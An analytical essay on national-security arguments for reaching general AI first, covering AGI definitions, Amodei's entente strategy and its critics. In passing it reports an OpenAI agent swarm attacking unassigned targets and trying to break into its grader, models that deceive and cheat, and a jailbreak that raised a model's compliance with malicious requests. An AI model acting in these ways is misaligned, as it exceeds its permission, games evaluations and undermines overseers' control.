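# National-security and defense arguments for reaching general AI first

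## General AI, narrow AI and what racing means

Executives of AI companies, policy writers and government officials who make the national-security argument for reaching general AI first say that democracies must build AI able to do essentially all human cognitive work before their rivals, particularly China, because their security will depend on it. The best-known version is the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage and then draw other states in. Some of his opponents think that nobody could control general AI, others would rather deter China or strike a bargain with it, and a few doubt that general AI is coming at all. Much of the disagreement arises because people on all sides use the words "general" and "race" to mean quite different things.

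### What counts as general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. This definition comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the physicist Max Tegmark uses it in *The Hopium Wars*, his essay against the entente strategy. OpenAI instead defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labor. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both breadth and proficiency.

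In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) sort the competing milestones for general AI by whose work the machine must match: that of AI researchers, scientists in general, everyone who does cognitive work, or all workers, including bricklayers. They think AI may well pass these milestones in roughly that order. If so, two people can honestly disagree about whether the same machine is general AI. Some already say that general AI exists, while others put it decades away. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech who thinks general AI has almost no chance of appearing, rightly complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that the definitions are "all over the map".

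Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology to engineering. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

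Powerful AI requires more skill, speed and copies than general AI, since a single copy that matches people at human speed would already count as general AI. It arguably requires less breadth, because a machine could qualify by excelling in "most relevant fields" and so might design missiles brilliantly but handle a supply depot's paperwork badly. Negele and colleagues suggest that a Nobel-caliber AI scientist may be easier to build than an AI that reliably does mundane office work, because science may offer an easier training environment.

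Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in every field. Negele and colleagues find that it has even fewer and vaguer definitions than AGI. Since September 2026, US officials have also used the word for AI of any kind, so its use in a government statement doesn't show which meaning the speaker intends. These differences matter for security claims because a good reason to expect general AI by some date is not by itself a reason to expect a machine that could defeat a nuclear deterrent by then.

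Intelligence also does not remove every other shortage. Amodei himself lists what would hold back even a country of geniuses: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and physics. He applies the economic idea of marginal returns, using the example of an air force that gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. The same reasoning applies to any promised defensive benefit. If the bottleneck is factory capacity or a test range, more intelligence helps only if it finds a way around that limit, which may take years.

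### Four kinds of system

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain. One example is a program that reads radar returns and predicts where an incoming missile will land. It may do this far better than any person, but it can do nothing else. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow systems as ones that people usually have to reprogram when the context or specification changes even a little. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is also narrow, yet it plays at a level that almost no human reaches.

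A specialized system built on a general model looks narrow from outside because its makers have added tools and limits to suit the model to one job. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that are deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. (Anthropic is describing a rival and lobbies for tighter controls on it.) A swarm controller has one job, but the model inside it can also write code and answer questions about history.

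Frontier models are the most capable general models available at a given time, and their owners can use them for many jobs without building a new system for each. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The distinction between general and specialized systems is not sharp, because restricting the same model to a fixed set of tools and one browser's code would make it a specialized bug-fixer.

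General AI, in the sense of a machine that can do essentially all of this work, has no agreed example, so its defense uses are still projections. For example, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, and plenty left over for science. He is describing a replacement for most of a defense establishment's thinking staff, whereas a narrow AI might improve a radar program.

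### Why "narrow or general" is the wrong question

Researchers have mostly stopped treating generality as all-or-nothing. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, rates a system separately on how well it performs, how many kinds of task it covers, and how autonomous it is. AlphaGo rates very high on performance but is narrow, while a chatbot can be broad and mediocre. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the framework has only two values for breadth, "narrow" and "general", an objection that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels instead, the highest being a system that can perform the entire range of human cognitive tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024)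 only adds a "broad" column between the original two.

European rules use the term "general-purpose AI models", which can be confused with AGI. Negele and colleagues point out that this legal term sets a much lower bar than AGI. A model qualifies if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, even if it falls short of people at some tasks.

Suppose a minister proposes to build narrow AI for defense but not general AI. The radar program fits the proposal. The swarm controller and the bug-fixer might not, because each contains a general model that someone has to train. The minister would have to say whether that training may continue, up to what level of ability, and with what limits on use. Likewise, a company that cites the Firefox repairs as proof that democracies need general AI still has to show what a more general model would add, because the repairs are evidence only of what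 a model of April 2026 could do.

Tool AI, Tegmark's preferred alternative, cuts across all four kinds. He defines it in *The Hopium Wars* as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This definition depends mostly on control and very little on breadth. A very broad system would qualify if its operators could reliably direct and stop it, and Tegmark excludes general AI only because nobody yet knows how to control it. Even a narrow weapon would fail the definition if its crew could not call it off. He counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders don't want to lose control of their technology, but that is a weak reason, since they could want control without having it.

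### Three things called racing

"Race", like "general", is ambiguous. It can mean building general AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. It can mean keeping a lead over a rival, measured by how many months one country's best models precede another's of equal capability. It can also mean putting existing AI to use faster in ministries, factories and armed forces. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026) quotes from Reuters in *AI slow down*, could refer to any of these.

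In its 2028 paper, Anthropic itself objects that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficiency, adoption and robotics than in AGI.

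Mythos Preview shows how much the three can differ. The Firefox repairs are an argument for using an existing model quickly. While a hospital or a power company goes without such a model, known kinds of flaws stay open, and a more general model next year does nothing to protect it in the meantime. Anthropic argues from the same model that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Beijing would have had first access to a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. That is an argument for a lead, and it would hold just as well if both countries had reached this capability two years later, in the same order. Neither argument gives a reason to build general AI sooner without a further claim, such as that the rival will reach it on a fixed date whatever the leader does.

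Some people now defend one kind of racing while rejecting another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, and Kumari reports that he still wants democracies to keep their lead over China. Whether both are possible depends on how much Chinese progress depends on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work closely. If following closely saves Chinese laboratories six months, and American laboratories hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap may barely change. This example uses round numbers, and a cut in American computing power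 would shrink the lead more than a delay in release, but it shows that slowing down does not necessarily mean falling behind.

Four technical terms come up whenever people argue about the lead.

- Compute is the chips and processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of a frontier model.
- Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. In October 2022 and again in 2023 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them.
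- Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so as to copy its abilities cheaply. Chan accepts that Chinese laboratories have done this on a large scale, but thinks it explains only part of their progress.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters its developer has published, so that anyone can download it, run it and alter it. Anyone can also strip out its safeguards.

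### The argument in five premises

The argument for reaching general AI first has five premises. Most of them appear in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though he does not number them. The full conclusion, that democracies should hurry to build general AI for their security, requires all five.

1. General AI is near. Amodei expects powerful AI if the present trend, in which models improve predictably with more compute, lasts another year or two. Negele and colleagues, writing in 2025, thought 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AGI, with some chance of an earlier date. Lindsay rejects the premise outright.
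2. General AI brings security benefits that lesser systems cannot. If a benefit is available from a radar program or from a model already on the market, it belongs to the case for faster adoption.
3. Arriving first matters. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. A lead of a few months might be worth far less, and the premise has to hold for the lead that a country can actually get.
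4. Democracies can win a lead and keep it. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could lock in 12 to 24 months if they tighten export controls and stop distillation.
5. The leader can control the system and will use it well. Amodei does not take this for granted. He wants compulsory outside tests of frontier models, including tests for loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them any longer. He also wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures, because a drone army could carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

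## The entente strategy and its published versions

Amodei proposed the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he saw no similar reason to expect it to favor democracy or peace, since it can help either side of a conflict. If anything, he thought autocrats stood to gain more, because they depend on propaganda and surveillance, which AI makes much more effective. He concluded that democracies would have to push the outcome in their favor themselves, which required an advantage over autocracies when powerful AI arrived.

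### Why democracies should be first

Amodei made the case more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argues that nobody can stop the development of powerful AI. Building it takes little more than data and raw computation, so if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would continue, and nobody has a way to make them stop. Some state may therefore be the first to own a "country of geniuses". If its military controlled all of it and no other state had anything similar, he thinks that state would outwit the others at every turn, as humans would outwit mice.

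He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, because powerful AI might find ways to track nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda so gradually that its leaders never reached a moment when a nuclear threat made sense. To the objection that drones can fight drones and cyberdefense will improve along with cyberattack, he answers that these countermeasures would themselves need AI of comparable power, so a country would still need such AI to defend itself. And since each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever is ahead when that process starts may extend their lead.

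Amodei argues from precaution. He concedes that the attacks on the nuclear deterrent may prove infeasible, and claims only that the stakes are too high to rely on the deterrent. But precaution also counts against building such a system at all, since he believes its owner might lose control of it. He avoids that conclusion by claiming that nobody can stop the technology, so his argument depends more on this claim than on any guess about whether submarines are vulnerable.

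Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics matter too. These are good questions, and Amodei's 2024 essay doesn't answer them, though later versions of the strategy at least give a figure for the lead.

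In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (also titled *The Hopium Wars*), Tegmark writes that both Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, call the strategy the "entente". He thinks the strategy works against American security. The evidence that RAND uses the name is thin. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei says that the phrase is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper, which lays out roughly the plan he describes. Somebody at RAND was therefore probably using the name in a draft in 2024, but this does not show that RAND as an institution had adopted the name or the strategy. The paper may also appear under another title or not at all.

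### The mechanism, step by step

First, the coalition secures its supply chain. The most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, as Anthropic points out in its 2028 paper, so no single country can do this alone. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants members to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other.

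Next, it scales quickly, meaning its companies use those chips to train larger models sooner. Anthropic expects an early advantage in compute to grow. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better training methods, and the resulting models can do more of the research themselves.

Meanwhile the coalition keeps chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. Amodei calls this perhaps the most important single action that democracies can take. He thinks it can delay China by a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips. The bet is that powerful AI will arrive within those few years. He would refuse the sales even if it were much further off, because he thinks China means to build its own industry anyway and imported chips would only help it do so. That may well be right as trade policy, but if powerful AI came in 2045, a delay that ended in the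 early 2030s would do little for the strategy.

The coalition then turns its AI into military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. In 2024 he gave almost no detail about this. By June 2026 he wanted members to defend each other with AI and against their adversaries' AI, and together to produce enough cyberdefenses, drones, AI-driven manufacturing and secure computing capacity for classified work. They would also share their AI systems' findings from intelligence collection.

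The coalition would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they support its strategy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. In what he calls a dream scenario for these benefits, developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person within 5 to 10 years.

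Finally, the coalition isolates whoever is left. Each country that joins makes staying outside less attractive, until even the worst adversaries do better by accepting the same bargain. They stop competing with the democracies, and in return they receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. Democracies could then use their better AI to give people in autocracies information that those governments cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

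This last step is the least worked out, and the later versions make it harder. In 2024 a country had to stop competing in order to join. By June 2026 it also had to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Norway could accept those terms easily, but the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up tools that help keep it in power, and from the Party's point of view even a cure for cancer would not make up for that. Amodei seems to see the difficulty, because he adds that even if some countries never join, the coalition will be in the best position to contain and outcompete them. Containing those countries is a more believable aim than converting them, but it looks more like the Cold War than like its end in 1991, and it leaves a rival outside with every reason to catch up.

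### How the versions differ

The table compares the five main versions. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, also argued for roughly the denial step alone in the Wall Street Journal, calling for tighter export controls to keep the American lead over China.

| Version | Threat | Lead sought | Purpose of the lead | Limits on democracies |
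|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Autocracies that overpower democracies or abuse their own people | A clear advantage, "even just a temporary one" | To set the terms on which powerful AI arrives and draw other states in | Hardly any |
| January 2026, Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | A worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, most likely under the Chinese Communist Party | A few years | To build AI more carefully and contain autocracies | No mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home; great caution with autonomous weapons |
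| May 2026, Anthropic, *2028* | A Chinese AI industry level with the American one | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | To set norms, deter attacks, gain bargaining power and allow safety work | None in particular |
| June 2026, Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Military inferiority and permanent repression | No figure | Mutual defense and a growing coalition | Compulsory model tests; no autonomous weapons at home; tighter privacy law |
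| September 2026, Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Loss of control and misuse, along with a Chinese overtaking | The present American lead | To gain a year or two for safety work | Outside evaluators inside companies; common limits on speed |

The range of threats widened and then narrowed again. In January 2026 Amodei ranked four kinds of actor that might seize power with AI: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own. Four months later, in a paper meant to persuade American policymakers, Anthropic wrote almost entirely about the Chinese Communist Party. It asked Washington to close loopholes in export controls, stop distillation and sell American AI abroad, but it set no limits on Washington's own use of the technology. The May paper therefore presented a noticeably more comfortable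 version of the strategy. Amodei brought the limits back in June, in more detail than before.

The size of the lead is also less settled than the table suggests. Anthropic expects that if American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, China will not match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030, and that such an advantage would deter aggression. Yet a month later, in his comparison of crushing superiority to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, Amodei gave the leader three years. A 12-month lead may be enough, but neither text explains how military advantage grows with each month, which is what Bauschard asks for.

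In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, China is only a few months behind and puts AI to use faster. Democracies then have no security advantage over China in AI, although they developed the technology first. So on Anthropic's own account, developing it first gives no security advantage by itself. The lead has to be long enough, and the leader has to use the technology at least as well as the follower.

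Anthropic is also an advocate, and it chose two scenarios at the ends of a range. In one, Congress tightens the controls and nearly everything goes well, while in the other, Congress does nothing and China catches up. Anthropic leaves out the cases in between, such as one where China catches up using its own chips despite the controls, or one where the United States gains its two-year lead and wastes it.

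### How a lead could buy safety

Two arguments appear in most of the later versions. One is that a commanding lead makes it easier to be careful. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, American companies will feel more pressure to release models before taking sensible precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI with more attention to its risks. With a lead of 18 months, an American company could hold back a worrying model for six months of tests and still be a year ahead.

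Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories would be less careful leaders. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

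That is a big difference, and it is relevant to who should lead, but not to the other half of the argument, that a close race makes American companies careless. Anthropic supports that claim with a plausible account of incentives, but names no company that skipped a test, and no government that dropped a law, because of China.

There is a more awkward problem. A company feels the most pressure from its nearest competitor, and the nearest competitor may be across town. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now dominate the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the present danger on a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' money. If they are right, China could fall five years behind and OpenAI would still be hurrying to beat Anthropic. Amodei accepts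 this, and wants a common legal framework to restrain the race within the democracies. So the lead makes it easier for legislators to act, but they still have to do it. (Whether companies have in fact used their leads for safety is a matter of record, and a separate one.)

How the lead comes about also matters. Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous level of AI in 2029 and China in 2030. If export controls delay China until 2032, the Americans can take until 2031 and still be a year ahead, which gives them two more years for safety work. If the Americans instead speed up and get there in 2027, they are three years ahead, but China still arrives in 2030, so nobody has gained any time before that deadline. The Americans would have the dangerous system for longer before then, which has some value because they will learn more from testing it than from testing weaker systems. But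 the system also has longer to go wrong, and if Chinese laboratories copy the American models, they may arrive before 2030. The safety argument therefore supports denying chips to China much more strongly than it supports scaling quickly, even though both widen the lead.

Anthropic also claims that safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead. A weaker party has reason to bargain, but also reason to suspect that the stronger one wants to keep it weak. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to "curb" China's AI development. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The United States had nothing like a 24-month lead then, so modest cooperation, at least, doesn't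 seem to require one.

### Repression without enforcers

The other argument, made by Amodei and Anthropic, is that powerful AI could remove some of the limit on how cruel a regime can be. An autocrat needs people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and many of them refuse some orders. AI could do this work instead. An AI model can also refuse orders, but only if its makers train it to, and an autocrat would have a say in the training.

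Amodei describes several tools that such a regime might use. An AI could break into computer systems, read the messages there and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. A personal chatbot that knew its user for years could shape that user's opinions on almost anything. Ordinary people would have no comparable AI to defend themselves, so they might never be able to overthrow the regime, which is why he considers the threat worse than earlier tyrannies.

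As evidence, Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that officials could not have managed unaided. The example shows that AI already extends repression, but security agencies still ran the system, and facial recognition is a fairly ordinary form of narrow AI. Nobody has yet seen AI make the officials themselves unnecessary. That would probably need something close to powerful AI, since it would have to replace the judgment of informers, analysts and police officers as well as their observation.

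Even if the further step is possible, an American lead would only delay it. A state needs better AI than its neighbor to conquer that neighbor, but to repress its own people it only needs AI that is good enough, however far ahead American models are. A 24-month lead would therefore delay Beijing's acquisition of the necessary system by up to two years. Amodei more or less concedes the point when he warns that even a balance of power could leave the world split into spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power free to repress its own population.

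So this argument supports the entente only if democracies use the interval to make a lasting change. They might keep the regime from exporting its methods or conquering others, bargain with it while it is behind, or get uncensored information to its citizens. All of these are possible, but they depend on the last and weakest step of the strategy. The argument would be a much better reason to keep powerful AI from autocracies for good, but Amodei doesn't think anyone can keep it from them for more than a few years.

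Amodei applies the same reasoning to democracies. If a few people can operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, an elected president could use it to stay in office. He compares AI in the hands of democratic governments to an immune system, which people need but which can also attack the body. He therefore proposes more limits from one essay to the next. In January he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and suggested treating the worst uses of AI anywhere as crimes against humanity. In June he added a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He also wanted to stop the government from buying, for mass analysis, personal data that Americans have shared with companies, and to give anyone facing government action in court or before a regulator a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

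Those proposals are serious, but they have not yet been adopted. The strategy asks democracies to build the dangerous tools quickly, but the laws to restrain them have to go through legislatures, which usually act slowly. Amodei himself complains about this mismatch at some length in the June essay.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In October 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale up AI quickly. In January 2026 he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In September 2026 he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He appears to have changed his mind, and he says events over the summer influenced him.

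One of those events was a marked acceleration, which he attributes mostly to AI systems helping to build their successors. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

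He also explains why he opposed a pause in 2023. The models of that time, he says, were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI, and studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers would have plenty to do with an extra year or two. This is a reasonable answer, although it applies better to alignment research than to law, since legislators could have made good use of the time in 2023.

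The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backs limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation to keep China from taking the lead during a slowdown. This is consistent with his position in January, when he allowed for a "slight moderation" that democracies would make possible by first delaying China.

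Amodei's plan is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's figures for the American lead. In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the democracies alone now took "an extra year or two", they would use up all of the lead they hoped for, and considerably more than the lead they had. To stay ahead, they would need tighter controls to hold China back, Chinese laboratories to lose time because they have fewer new American models to learn from, or Beijing to agree to slow down as well. Amodei's plan allows for all of these, and he admits that agreement would be hard to verify. Alberto is less worried because he thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead. If he is right, Anthropic overstated the danger in May when it warned of a neck-and-neck race.

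Bauschard thinks the contradiction is about more than the speed of development. In the September essay, Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he also wants the United States to have an overwhelming advantage in it. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Pacing is an attempt to answer this by allowing extra time to learn how to keep control. It is a better answer than the 2024 essay had, but it works only if a year or two is enough, and Amodei claims only that the time could greatly reduce the risk.

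Anthropic's self-interest is also fair to raise. Karpf points out that the company is currently winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and export controls keep Chinese competitors short of chips. Although this doesn't make the reasoning wrong, it is a reason to get the key estimates, such as how far behind China is and how much the controls delay it, from people who don't work for Anthropic.

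In Part 2, dated November 2026, Amodei goes further in calling for limits on the pace of AI development but keeps the same position on China. He proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's position, which is that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. His point is about companies, but a leading country has the same effect, since rivals can copy its models and have a reason to hurry.

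## How other companies and governments make the case

Amodei usually makes clear which kind of AI he means and what he wants a lead for. Others who say America must be first, especially those in government, are often vaguer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the main exception. His long essay "Situational Awareness" appeared in June 2024, four months before Amodei proposed the entente strategy.

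### Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner extended the trends in computing power and training methods and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies would then run millions of copies of this AI. A decade of progress might take a year, and superintelligence would soon follow. Its owner could speed up weapons research in the same way. He compared the resulting military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which used far better technology to destroy a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers.

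This at least partly answers Bauschard's question of how a small advantage in models turns into military domination. If AI lets the leader do ten years of weapons research in one, a six-month lead is worth five years of research at the normal pace. But new weapons must still be tested and manufactured before an army can use them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics and so speed up factories too, which is a further forecast beyond faster research.

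His argument is also mostly about superintelligence. He cares about general AI mainly because it could do the research that leads to superintelligence. If a country had general AI but it didn't speed up that research, the country would get little of the advantage he describes.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race argument, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake." He wanted a trillion-dollar program of datacenters and power plants. He thought startups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies or manage superintelligence safely, so he expected the US government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028. Amodei instead leaves the work to companies and asks the government to regulate them.

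### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that AI had only two possible futures. Either the United States and its allies would lead and spread the benefits, or authoritarian states would lead and use AI to keep and extend their power.

In March 2025 Christopher Lehane of OpenAI made the argument in a submission to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) opened with Trump's commitment to "America's global dominance" in AI. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with the autocratic AI of the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, at least one for every proposal. Lehane cited competition with China as a reason to build datacenters faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen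 copyright limits on training data.

All of those measures would help a company that sold only today's models, so the submission makes a case for the American AI industry as a whole, and the prospect of general AI adds little to it. The argument also relies heavily on the word "democratic". A government can still buy a model built in California under democratic principles and use it to read every citizen's messages. The law on a model's use matters more here than its origin, which is why Amodei keeps adding limits on what democracies may do at home. Altman's two options also leave out the possibility that neither side controls the most capable systems.

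### Alexandr Wang, before and after

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that "America must win the AI war." Scale prepares data for training AI models and works for the Pentagon. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* that the advertisement pointed readers to a five-point plan for the federal government to invest more in AI and change its spending priorities. In the accompanying letter, Wang also asked for federal standards for testing AI systems and offered Scale as a partner in winning the AI war.

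He had earlier told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into its fighting forces fastest and most effectively wins. This may be correct, but it is a claim about adoption, so an army could act on it with the models it already has.

By November 2026 Wang was chief AI officer at Meta, and he was worried instead about whether people could control superintelligence, which he thinks is arriving. In an essay quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He doesn't accept a "handover" of society to such systems. He also attacks the belief in the industry, which he calls lazy, that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is how to build it safely.

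The two positions are compatible, because a country can hurry to put existing AI into its armed forces and still refuse to build something it can't control. But Wang's essay conflicts with arguments like Amodei's that democracies must build powerful AI because nobody can stop its development. Wang denies that this development is inevitable, but he offers little support. In a follow-up post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he says that leaders matter and points to Meta's delay of its Muse model. Meta's restraint would not bind a Chinese laboratory, or even OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

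Wang's main evidence is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic says he found the proof with the company's model Claude. Wang writes that many physicists would call the discovery of the atomic bomb homework compared with that problem. He may be right, but physics was only one of the difficulties with the bomb, and most of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Wang himself says that AI still lacks know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and a weapons program needs a great deal of all three.

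### What Washington has asked for

Transformer traces official interest in general AI to the Biden administration. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some senior officials came to think that general AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Their main response was to cut China's supply of advanced chips.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. In November 2024, its first main recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and the highest priority under defense procurement rules for the supplies those companies needed.

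The commission's statement is the only American official one discussed here that plainly calls on the country to race to general AI, but its definition of AGI is unclear. It describes AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The added clause describes something close to superintelligence rather than general AI, and Congress would need to know which one it was funding.

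The Trump administration has mostly asked for leadership in frontier models and AI adoption rather than for reaching general AI first. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a race for global dominance. It says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and, in the same sentence, calls for leadership in applying AI. The plan's three pillars, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, would make sense even if no one ever built general AI.

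Some of the officials behind this policy doubt that AGI is coming soon. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, said winning means the world runs on American technology. He therefore preferred that China run its AI systems on American chips rather than build its own chips. Amodei, who also says he is trying to win the race with China, wants to deny it American chips.

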